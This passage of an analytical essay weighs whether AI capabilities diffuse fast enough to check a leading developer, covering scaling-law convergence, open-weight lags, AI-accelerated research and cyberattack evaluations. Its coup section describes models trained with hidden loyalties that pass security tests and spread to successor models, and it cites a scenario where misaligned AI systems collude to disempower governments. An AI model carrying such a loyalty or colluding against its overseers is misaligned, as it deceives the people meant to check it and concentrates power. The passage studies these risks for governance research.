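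That does not refute them, because the formula predicts a peak around 2027 for models with seven billion parameters. But the gap on the exam was largest in 2023 and 2024, too early for the training-based forecast. So the data give some support to the convergence of cheap models, but the claim that models with small *training* budgets catch up still rests mainly on the formula.

The formula also assumes that everyone shares in algorithmic progress. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tested this assumption in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. They separated the effects of training computation, improvements shared across the field, and advantages specific to one developer. Shared improvements were worth a 7.5-fold increase in computation between early 2023 and late 2024, close to the pace that Gundlach and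 colleagues assumed. But some developers of smaller models used computation up to 61 times more efficiently than others, so part of the progress is proprietary.

At the frontier, computation explained 80% to 90% of performance. The best model at the end of the period had used nearly 5,000 times as much computation as the best model at the start. This factor may well overstate how fast any one leader's use of computation grew, because it compares Meta's Llama 2 with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and relies on an outside estimate for GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to computing power.

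Proprietary progress delays convergence but doesn't prevent it, as long as followers' effective computation keeps growing exponentially at some rate. If followers get only a twofold yearly gain from algorithms while the leader still gets a 2.8-fold gain, the gap peaks at 0.28 and is 0.16 after ten years instead of 0.09.

It is harder to say whether loss measures what people care about. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5% risk of error. Their formula gives about 13 tokens when the gap between the models is at its peak, 30 after ten years and 220 after twenty. Even after twenty years, a paragraph would be enough for an ideal observer, though an ordinary reader would need much more. They also convert loss into exam scores and find that the gap in scores rises and falls in the same way. The leader's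 advantage lasts longer if a task requires several right answers in a row.

Loss also measures only the first stage of training. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward an AI system for solving problems or writing working code. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their argument holds for this stage. In their mathematical model, capabilities converge because all developers approach the same fixed target, the patterns in human text, but a system that learns from its own attempts can go beyond that target.

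Evidence from late 2026 shows that this second stage matters a great deal. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using loss to compare developers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技 2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply. Two developers could therefore have the same loss even if one had much more capable models.

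Followers also use reinforcement learning, so none of this proves that a gap stays open. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared open-weight reasoning models with the same loss but different release dates. Among these models, capability rose about half as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall. A theory based only on loss would not account for any of that improvement, whether leaders or followers gain more from it.

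The leaders' loss has not followed a smooth curve either. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. With constant growth rates, the leader's loss should fall by less each year. OpenAI may have found better algorithms or data, or increased its spending faster, but outsiders cannot tell which from the curve alone. The cause matters because rivals can copy a published method but have to pay for computation themselves.

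### Meek and mighty metrics

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, July 2026) is a sequel to the first paper and shares all three of its authors. It drops the assumption that loss is the right measure of performance and examines under which measures the leader and follower would converge.

They call any measure *P* a metric if it depends smoothly on training computation and never falls when computation rises. Let the follower's computation grow by a factor *a* each year and the leader's by a larger factor *b*, both above 1, from the same start *C*₀. The metric is *meek* if

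*P*(*b*ᵗ*C*₀) − *P*(*a*ᵗ*C*₀) → 0 as *t* increases,

whatever the start and the two growth factors. A metric that fails this test is *mighty*. On a mighty metric the gap may grow forever, or it may just settle at some constant size.

Their first theorem is that every metric with an upper limit is meek. Both developers' computation grows without end, so both scores keep rising towards the same limit and the difference between them goes to zero. For example, the score on an exam marked out of 100 is meek no matter how much faster the leader's budget grows. The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes, and the gap normally widens before it narrows.

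For metrics without an upper limit, the dividing line is the logarithm of the logarithm of computation. Provided the metric grows in a reasonably regular way, it is meek if and only if

*P*(*C*) / log log *C* → 0 as *C* increases.

The logarithms of the two developers' computation are *t* log *b* + log *C*₀ and *t* log *a* + log *C*₀. The difference between them grows every year, but their ratio approaches log *b* / log *a*. If we take logarithms again, the difference therefore approaches log(log *b* / log *a*), which is about 0.66 with the first paper's growth factors. For a metric that grows more slowly than log log *C*, the difference shrinks to zero.

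Increasing computation from 10²⁵ to 10⁵⁰ operations raises log log *C* only from 4.05 to 4.75. A metric without a ceiling therefore has to be almost flat to be meek, so in practice whether a metric is meek usually depends on whether it has a ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues also prove that the classification stays the same if computation grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, although convergence then takes longer.

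Their main example is two software engineers who use the same coding agents. The first has to check the agent's work every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible in each stretch. Her success rate cannot exceed 100%, so she eventually has no reason to pay for the leader's model. The second wants to hand over the longest project that the agent can finish with a tolerable risk of failure. Project length has no obvious limit, so the leader's model keeps getting more valuable to him.

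Both can be right, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an agent fails at each step with probability ε and the steps are independent. The longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. If the follower fails at 1% of steps and the leader at 0.1%, those tasks have about 69 and 690 steps. If the follower later reaches 0.1% and the leader 0.001%, their success rates per step differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the tasks have about 690 and 69,000 steps. The gap and ratio columns in the table above differ in the same way.

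Fogelson and colleagues apply this to METR's measure of AI progress, the *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. They assume that the leader's horizon doubles every seven months, starting from GPT-4 in March 2023, and that a fixed-budget follower moves along the same path at 55% of the speed. Their constants give these results:

| | Leader's horizon | Follower's horizon | Leader's success on four-hour tasks | Follower's success on four-hour tasks |
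|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 87% | 41% |
| March 2033 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.9% | 92% |

For someone with four-hour tasks, the follower catches up between those dates, while for someone with very long projects it falls from about a fifteenth of the leader's horizon to less than a two-hundredth. These figures are stylised and not meant as a forecast. Their timing is probably out of date, since horizons of models released from 2024 on have doubled about every three and a half months, according to the online post *METR Time Horizons*. At that pace the follower would catch up sooner on short tasks and fall behind faster on long ones.

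### Doing well enough and doing better than a rival

Chess programs show how a lead can stop mattering for one task and still matter for another. A cheap phone can beat the world champion, so beating human players doesn't require a supercomputer, but the phone still loses to a stronger program. Research on board games has found that playing strength rises as a power of training computation. The win rate against a fixed opponent can't exceed 100%, so the returns to greater strength eventually diminish. In a contest between the leader and the follower, the leader's chances can keep improving unless both get close to perfect play, where returns also diminish.

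Gundlach and colleagues accept this limit on their argument. In adversarial settings, they write, an opponent looks for situations its rival handles badly, so a tiny average difference can decide who wins, as in a race. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of lawsuits and share trading, where a slightly faster trader can take the whole profit. Fogelson and colleagues add government contracts that go to whichever model performs best. Their theorems do not cover such prizes, which depend on both competitors' scores, and the leader could keep winning them after the gap had become too small to notice in ordinary use.

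Competition might still close the gap if followers invest where they are weakest. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) presents a model in which developers choose how much to invest in skills such as mathematics and coding to win comparisons with rival LLMs. The gaps vanish if returns diminish and each trailing developer keeps closing a fixed share of its distance to the leader. Diminishing returns alone are not enough. If performance is the logarithm of total investment, each extra dollar adds less, but a leader that doubles its total investment every year still pulls further ahead of a follower that increases its own by half each year.

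On LM Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, the leader's advantage over the tenth-ranked model fell by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and its advantage over the fiftieth fell by 66%. This is good evidence against a runaway lead in answering ordinary questions, especially since Arena ratings have no fixed maximum. But voters may stop noticing differences that would matter in a contest, and the site cannot rank models that only their developers have used.

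How well diffusion checks the company with a six-month lead depends largely on where its power comes from. If it sells translation or bookkeeping, a rival's model will soon do the job well enough for customers to leave, which is the protection that supporters of diffusion count on. But if the company can break into networks that others are defending, or outplay them in markets, a defender with last year's model may be little safer than before. Anyone who wants to rely on diffusion has to argue that the dangerous kinds of power also fade once rivals' models are good enough, and the theorems cannot show whether they do.

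Dangerous uses of AI differ in how much they benefit from more computation. Fogelson and colleagues note that guiding a novice through a key step in making a biological weapon may only require a model to pass some threshold. Such a capability would eventually reach many small developers, and restrictions on computing power would only delay them. In cyberattacks, reproducing a known software flaw is also a threshold task, but more computation may keep increasing the number of targets an attacker can hit, or how well the attack adapts to an active defender. Attackers and defenders may also need different skills, so a model that is slightly better at finding flaws may face another that is much better at repairing them. Fogelson and colleagues expect capability to stay concentrated in some fields and to spread in others.

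Even in the fields where AI capability spreads, the leader has time to use its advantage. With Gundlach and colleagues' numbers, the gap in loss takes about six years to halve from its peak. They suggest that the period of a wide gap could be a "governance window", when regulators have only a few organisations to watch and trusted developers can learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them. They add that the same period lets small groups accumulate power and influence.

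## Scenario studies and expert estimates of a permanent lead

The developers in these models improve at constant rates, but Cotra's warning that a lead of a few months could become overwhelming depends on those rates rising as AI takes over the research.

### A constant lag and a growing gap

One can measure capability in months of progress at today's pace. A rival four months behind now lacks four months of progress. If research ran three times as fast, the same four-month lag would amount to twelve months of progress. At ten times the speed, it would amount to forty, and the company with the six-month lead would be five years ahead.

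METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI can reliably complete on its own, gives a rough idea of what such gaps mean. It has been doubling about every four months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At that rate, if the rival's model can finish a project that takes a person one day, the leader's can finish a project of two days with a four-month lead, eight days with a twelve-month lead and about a thousand days with a forty-month lead. The last figure assumes that the trend holds for another ten doublings.

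The calculation also assumes that the rival stays four months behind, which depends on when its own research speeds up. Suppose the leader's model makes research ten times as fast, and the rival needs four more months of ordinary progress to match it. If the rival works at today's speed until then, the leader will by that time be ahead by forty months of progress at today's speed. Both then work ten times as fast, so the gap stays the same. The rival loses less ground if it can already speed up its research with somebody else's tools.

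| Rival's research speed while it catches up to that model | Gap afterwards, in months of progress at today's pace | Lag afterwards, in calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's speed | 40 | 4 months |
| Three times today's | 13 | About 6 weeks |
| Ten times today's | 4 | About 12 days |

In the bottom row, everyone's research speeds up at the same time, so the capability gap stays the same and the time lag almost disappears. The lag therefore depends heavily on whether the leader sells its best research model or keeps it in-house, which is why Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally.

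How long the acceleration lasts also matters. Suppose the leader works ten times as fast for one year and then drops back to today's pace. A rival following the same path four months behind stays fast for another four months, and the gap falls from forty months of work at today's pace to four. The leader would have been far ahead for about a year. If research keeps getting faster, the gap keeps widening even though the rival stays four months behind. A lead becomes permanent only if the acceleration continues, or if the leader uses the year to gain something that rivals can't later take away.

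Weapons are one such thing. Cotra thinks a company with exclusive use of a huge superintelligent workforce could plausibly develop weapons that threatened the US military. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to accelerate mathematics and computer science much more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. That is a reason to doubt that weapons would advance as fast as software. A company forty months ahead in AI might be only a little ahead in missiles, which it would have to build and test. It would have its full lead in hacking, which needs no factory.

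MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring about a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The world's research effort now grows by less than 5% a year, while by their estimate the total cognitive labour done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast as that done by humans. Once the two totals are similar in size, growth in their sum will come mainly from AI. But people and institutions do not speed up to match. To illustrate this, they imagine the twentieth century running at ten times the speed. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a deadline of even twenty-four hours would have led to a much riskier course.

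Slow institutions are a problem for both accountability and diffusion. Fifteen years of progress at today's pace would happen in the eighteen months a legislature might take to pass a law. A hospital that takes six months to replace vulnerable software would face five years' worth of new attack methods, even if a good defensive model were on sale.

Cotra adds two reasons why keeping several companies evenly matched might not be enough. A tighter race leaves each company less time to make its systems safe. If the armed forces of rival countries all rely on AI trained in similar ways, their systems could also share the same faults. Madison's argument that ambition counteracts ambition depends on rivals continuing to oppose each other, but in the *AI 2027* scenario, which Cotra cites, misaligned American and Chinese systems cooperate to disempower both governments.

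The five scenarios in *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, differ in whether AI-automated research brings rapid growth in capability or progress levels off, and in whether a single actor dominates development or several compete. If Cotra is right, these two variables are linked, because fast automated research would tend to turn several competitors into one dominant actor. The link would be weak if all the competitors sped up together.

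### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures about its own research. One internal experiment looked at difficult decisions about what to do next in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Research may not go much faster even if AI takes over a good deal of it. Suppose AI did a quarter of a project instantly, while the rest took as long as before. The project would take three-quarters of the old time, so research would be about 1.33 times as fast. AI would have to take over two-thirds of the work to make research three times as fast, and 90% to make it ten times as fast. This is a rough guide, since AI also helps with the work that people lead, and the work it leads still takes time.

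Anthropic's own assessment fits this arithmetic. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company's August 2026 Risk Report states that AI makes research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, even though Claude writes a large majority of the code in the company's products. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of that code has become the bottleneck. It also describes three futures that Anthropic considers possible: progress could stall, which the company thinks unlikely; people could keep choosing the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more; or AI could improve itself without them.

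Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also credits AI with faster progress. He told the *Financial Times* in November 2026 that AI systems helping to build their successors had been a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). The systems help researchers design models, generate training data and find errors, but he did not claim that the process ran on its own. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, each with a different balance of speed and depth. That pace is limited evidence of faster progress, because a company can release variants more quickly without improving its best model any faster.

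Amodei makes the strongest claim, in an essay quoted by rahulxyz (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*. He writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly builds the next generation, and concludes that developers must slow down. rahulxyz, a pseudonymous critic, would ignore whatever the companies say about risk, because they kept releasing stronger models after making such statements. That is a fair reason to distrust their promises, but a claim about the speed of research can be compared with other evidence. Amodei's claim at least fits the faster fall in OpenAI's loss since early 2026, whatever caused that fall.

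A faster trend is weak evidence by itself. METR's horizon was already growing faster with the models of 2024, when AI did very little research, and more money, more chips and new training methods can also speed things up. Anthropic's comparison with unaided research is more relevant to Cotra's argument, and it shows a less than twofold speed-up. At that rate, a four-month lag equals less than eight months of unaided work. The speed-up is also happening at several leading companies at once, which resembles the bottom row of the table more than the top. This gives some support to the case for diffusion, though perhaps not for long if Claude's research judgment keeps improving as it did between November 2025 and April 2026.

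### What diffusion would do about a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, work out how someone might turn a temporary lead into lasting rule. They consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computers. With such systems, a small group or even one person might seize power in an established democracy. Davidson and his co-authors identify three things that would make this easier.

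The most basic risk is an AI workforce that obeys one person. Even a dictator now needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, and any of them may refuse. If machines replace them, a ruler no longer has to persuade anyone. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the army, where a head of state might push for autonomous weapons that put his commands above the law. They accept that armies will be cautious about weapons that fire on their own, but expect competition between countries to overcome some of that caution. After a coup, the ruler could replace even the people who helped him, so he would not have to fear them.

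Diffusion does little about this danger. A president whose drones obey only him needs a model that is good enough, not the best in the world. His citizens might all have the same model on their laptops and still be unable to stop him. Cheap, widely available AI could even help more heads of state build such a force.

Exclusive access poses a different danger, in which a few executives or officials use capabilities that nobody else has to gain more and more power until they can stage a coup. Because this takes time, rivals that catch up quickly could interrupt it. Diffusion would remove exclusive access if defenders got an equally good model before the group was ready to act, but in Cotra's fast scenario they probably would not. A government might also keep military models for itself, in which case a competitive market for chatbots would not help.

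Secret loyalties are harder to judge. A developer could train a model to serve one person while it appears to serve the law. Davidson and colleagues give the example of military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup. A chief executive who had already replaced his staff with AI could order the AI to build this loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could then pass it on to later ones, and no other human would need to know.

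If a country bought its military systems from several independent developers, one compromised supplier would control only part of the army, and rival engineers might find the hidden loyalty. Diffusion helps in that respect, but Davidson and colleagues note that a whole AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems, and if the compromised model has open weights, other developers may build on it and unknowingly pass the loyalty on. Many products would then look independent while having the same hidden loyalty. Buyers would need to know where each model came from and have someone examine it.

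Diffusion could remove exclusive access and might help against secret loyalties, but it would do almost nothing about loyal AI armies, which are mainly a danger from governments. An outside body that audits AI companies would offer little protection against a president who commands both the army and the auditors. Only a court or legislature that can still refuse him would offer much protection, and it must be able to refuse before the machines are in service.

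### One forecaster's odds

The most explicit recent estimates come from a post by nonplus in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026. Assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend, nonplus estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will control humanity's future. Routes through the leaders of AI companies account for only about 8 percentage points of that total. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected head of government who joins forces with a leading AI company.

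Anyone who doubts either assumption has to reduce the 23%. For example, someone who sees a 70% chance of superintelligence this century, and a 50% chance that alignment is solved if it arrives, would put the total for these scenarios at 0.7 × 0.5 × 23%, or about 8%. The company routes would then come to about 3%. That person might be more worried about AI overall, because the half of superintelligence cases where alignment isn't solved includes systems that nobody controls.

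The estimates deserve little weight as numbers. nonplus combined gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs were also gut feelings, and gave wide ranges. Multiplying guesses makes the result very sensitive to each one. If a route to power requires four things to go right for the plotters, and each has a 70% chance given the earlier ones, the route has a 24% chance of succeeding. That falls to 13% if each chance is 60% and rises to 41% if each is 80%. Few people can tell a 60% chance from an 80% chance in a situation that has never occurred. The company figure is above the 0.4% threshold in the invented calculation about building checks early and below the 19.8% threshold that applied when capture was common, so it could not settle that argument even if it were exact.

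nonplus ranks company leaders low because their own government could notice a company growing dangerously strong and step in. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also rates a private company as less likely to end up ruling the world than a government project or an international consortium. The government starts with far more soldiers and weapons and can monitor what the company does.

This reasoning is persuasive for a slow takeoff. In a fast one, officials might notice too late or fail to understand what they saw, and they might depend on the company's own models to explain it. Forethought leaves open how fast and how concentrated such an acceleration would be. A reader of Cotra's essay who posts as Linch thought nationalisation more likely than a company overpowering the state. If that happened, the executive branch would control which models were released and what values they were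 trained to follow. A government's power over companies keeps the risk from company leaders low, but it would then also make heads of government dangerous.

The route in which an elected leader joins forces with an AI company depends on a willing company, so it would also be harder if the company's staff, board or regulator could refuse. Accountability for companies might therefore reduce more of the 23% than the 8 points under company leaders, provided the regulator did not answer to the same elected leader.

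### Losing leverage without a takeover

All of these scenarios end with somebody in charge. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup report, told Qureshi in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in December 2025 that gradual changes could concentrate power, as could deliberate attempts to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes how people could lose control without a plotter, a coup or a sudden jump in capability. This is a problem for both accountability and diffusion, because the argument would still apply if every AI company obeyed its regulator and everyone had access to the best models.

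Kulveit and colleagues begin with why economies and states serve people as well as they do. Part of the reason is deliberate action, such as voting, boycotts and strikes, but they think the larger part is that these systems cannot run without people. Wages have made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A café sells coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. The economy serves people without anyone having to design it that way. They call this implicit alignment and suggest that we overlook it because we have never seen an economy without it.

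If AI does the work better and more cheaply than people, wages fall, and so does the consumer spending that companies use to learn what people want. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to listen to citizens whose work no longer funds them. These changes reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more of them.

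This can happen without people becoming poor. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers receive 60, and then grows tenfold while their share falls to 10%. Workers now receive 100 units, so they are better off, but they direct 10% of the economy instead of 60%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It could become absolute if AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, so that even a larger income no longer covered food and heating.

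Competition drives the process, which is a problem for supporters of diffusion. If there were a hundred equally capable companies instead of one leader, each could cut costs by letting AI choose its suppliers and investments, and any that insisted on human approval would lose business to the others. The monopolist with the six-month lead could afford to keep its staff. Giving every worker a personal AI does not restore the bargaining power of a strike either, because the employer has the same AI and can do without the worker. Bargaining power then depends more on who owns the data centres, the land and the power stations.

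Accountability faces a different problem, because a forum such as a parliament needs an actor to question. Here each firm lawfully and sensibly automates a few jobs, and no single decision disempowers anyone. Automation could also weaken the forum's own authority. King John's barons could enforce Magna Carta because they had soldiers, and modern legislatures are strong partly because the state needs taxpayers, workers and recruits. If automation reduced that need, a parliament could keep all its formal powers while the people it represents had less and less to withhold from the state.

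It is uncertain how far this would go. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress levels off while employers still need people for much of their work, workers keep some leverage. People would also have AI advisers. If the advisers were honest, voters could ask them where an arrangement was leading and reject it while they still could. Honest advice would help less where firms or countries feared falling behind each other, since they might all understand the danger and go ahead anyway.

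Political power also has sources other than labour. Pensioners do little paid work but have plenty of influence in most democracies, though the state still needs the workers they live among. Countries with large oil revenues are closer to the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe, and their record is mixed. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and kept them, while several Gulf monarchies tax their citizens lightly and give them little say. If AI profits work like oil revenue, it would matter a great deal whether citizens had secured ownership and enforceable rights before the state stopped needing their work.

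## Measurements of what spreads and what stays concentrated

Diffusion can check concentrated AI power only if followers catch up with the leaders soon, and since 2025 several groups have measured how long that takes. Their estimates range from three to ten months, partly because they tested different skills and partly because they calculated the lag differently. Other researchers have measured who has the computing power and the customers.

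### How to measure a lag

The Epoch Capabilities Index, built by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. This common scale can be used to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The lag at a given score is the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open-weight model to do so.

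In October 2025, Epoch AI compared models going back to January 2023 and found that open models lagged the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Individual cases varied even more. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about fourteen months after GPT-4's release, but Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model in the summer of 2024, and there was no gap until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

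Epoch AI estimated the gap again in May 2026 with a different method. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model available and calculated how long a better closed model had existed. The average was four months. The increase from three months to four may not reflect a real change, since the method was different and the first estimate was very uncertain.

How far one developer trails another depends on how the lag is counted. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scores 150 on the index. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, came out in January 2026 and scores 148.2, close enough that the difference could be noise. Kimi K2.6 followed in April with 151.6. If a near-tie counts as catching up, Moonshot took less than six months, but if the follower has to score higher, it took more than eight. The lag for Kimi K2.6 falls to about five months if it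 is measured from mid-November 2025, just before Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the best score to 153.

Epoch AI's second study measures the lag from a late starting point, as in the last of these counts, and uses a lenient standard for catching up. It recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted a follower as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When the study required a higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

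### Why the estimates differ

Testers have studied hacking more closely than any other skill. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its first estimate of the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave Epoch AI's figure in October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a visual reasoning test in which models interpret photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. An analysis posted on an online forum in 2026 compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private.

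| Source | Skill tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 (6 if the follower must score higher) |
| Forum analysis, 2026 | General, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| Forum analysis, 2026 | General, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 |
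| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The forum analysis set thresholds roughly every five percentage points on each benchmark and measured how long after a closed model open-weight models reached each one. The lag was nearly twice as long on private benchmarks, whose questions developers are not supposed to have seen. The most likely reason is that developers of open-weight models train on public test questions or close imitations, either deliberately or because they failed to remove them from their data. Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. Most real work resembles a private test because nobody publishes the answers in advance, so the longer lag is probably the better guide to what a business would notice.

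The private figures may be somewhat too high. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model look weaker than it is. OpenAI also had access to material from one of the private tests, which could have raised its models' scores.

The two estimates for hacking differ partly because they measure the lag at different times. AISI counted up to the day the open-weight model came out. Epoch AI measured how far behind the best open-weight model was in October, and that lag grows every day until someone releases a better one. The best open-weight model then was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score on Epoch's hacking index as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). But people were already using GLM-5.3 by August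 21, when Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) discussed it in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, so it passed GPT-5.4 within about five and a half months, which is inside AISI's range.

AISI's range is wide because the lag depended on the task. It gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI also had the models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a Claude model from November 2025 on that test, so it was nearly seven months behind. That fits Fogelson and colleagues' point that a leader keeps its advantage longer on long projects. AISI treats the long test as weaker evidence because it had fewer such simulations and could not tell whether a model stalled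 because it lacked hacking skill or because it failed to keep track of a long task.

A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 and judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

Whether a follower has "caught up" can also depend on the purpose of the comparison. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) announced for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that open-weight models comparable to Claude Mythos Preview had arrived. Anthropic had introduced Mythos Preview five months earlier as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without help. Mantell and Stewart score Mythos Preview at 165, five points above GLM-5.3. Both assessments may be right, because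 a model can be capable of building such attacks and still be worse at it than Mythos Preview.

Closed rivals catch up much faster than open-weight models. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), GPT-5.5 finished AISI's 32-step attack in two of ten runs within about a month of Mythos Preview's announcement. Mythos Preview had finished it in three of ten, and no earlier model had finished it. The lag was a few weeks for OpenAI and several months for anyone who needed open weights. When David Sacks pointed to five large companies competing at the frontier, he was relying on the shorter lag. A hospital that doesn't want to depend on any of those companies has to wait several months for open weights.

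### The test of Kimi K3.1 Pro

AISI warned in July that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. British and American government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 that month, and the first signs were that Moonshot, at least, would not repeat the jump. In one test, models had to turn software flaws into attacks that let them run their own code on the target. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that Kimi K3 succeeded in none of 41 attempts, while the most capable models succeeded in 20 on average. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives Kimi K3's overall score as 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading American models.

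Moonshot released an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with the Anthropic model that had represented the closed frontier in June. The models had to break into three simulated company networks with better defences than AISI's earlier ones. AISI switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5 but ran Kimi as Moonshot had released it, and Kimi refused nothing.

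*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports the two models' results on three networks. On the first, the models started inside and had to complete 23 steps while antivirus software ran on every machine. Kimi finished in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, where they started outside with no passwords, Kimi finished once in ten attempts, and Mythos 5 got no further than step 21. The third network's designers had planted no weaknesses and knew of no way in, and neither model broke into it in twelve attempts each.

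AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held, since Kimi came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5. The jump of spring 2026 therefore reached open weights on roughly the usual schedule. But three successes in only ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so one of the models could be much better than the other. There were also no human defenders, and models faced no consequences for setting off an alarm.

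AISI did not test the ability to write new attacks on software flaws, on which Kimi K3 had scored zero. Kimi K3.1 Pro may still be far behind in this skill, partly because Moonshot chose to limit it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot says it removed hacking data before publishing the weights. If so, a measured lag can reflect what a developer decided to leave out, and another developer with the same resources could close it sooner.

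The leaders' models had improved in the meantime, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into the third network in every run they completed. An attacker with Kimi K3.1 Pro could now do roughly what the leaders' models could do in June, but a company wanting to test its own well-secured network would still need the leaders' newest models.

### What a lag does not measure

All these studies measure the lag from when a closed model is released or, at the earliest, announced. If a company uses a model internally for three months before announcing and releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after release, then the company had that capability to itself for up to seven months. Epoch AI acknowledges that leading developers do not always release their most capable models. Cotra's argument is mainly about those unreleased models, so a short lag between public releases is only indirect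 evidence against it.

Followers may also be fast because they copy. In distillation, a developer collects answers from a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate them. This is much cheaper than developing the same skills from scratch, but it works only while the leader sells access. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so uneven. Anthropic blocks advanced questions about attacking computers, so answers collected from Claude would contain few examples of that skill. A model trained on them could do well on ordinary benchmarks and still fail at hacking.

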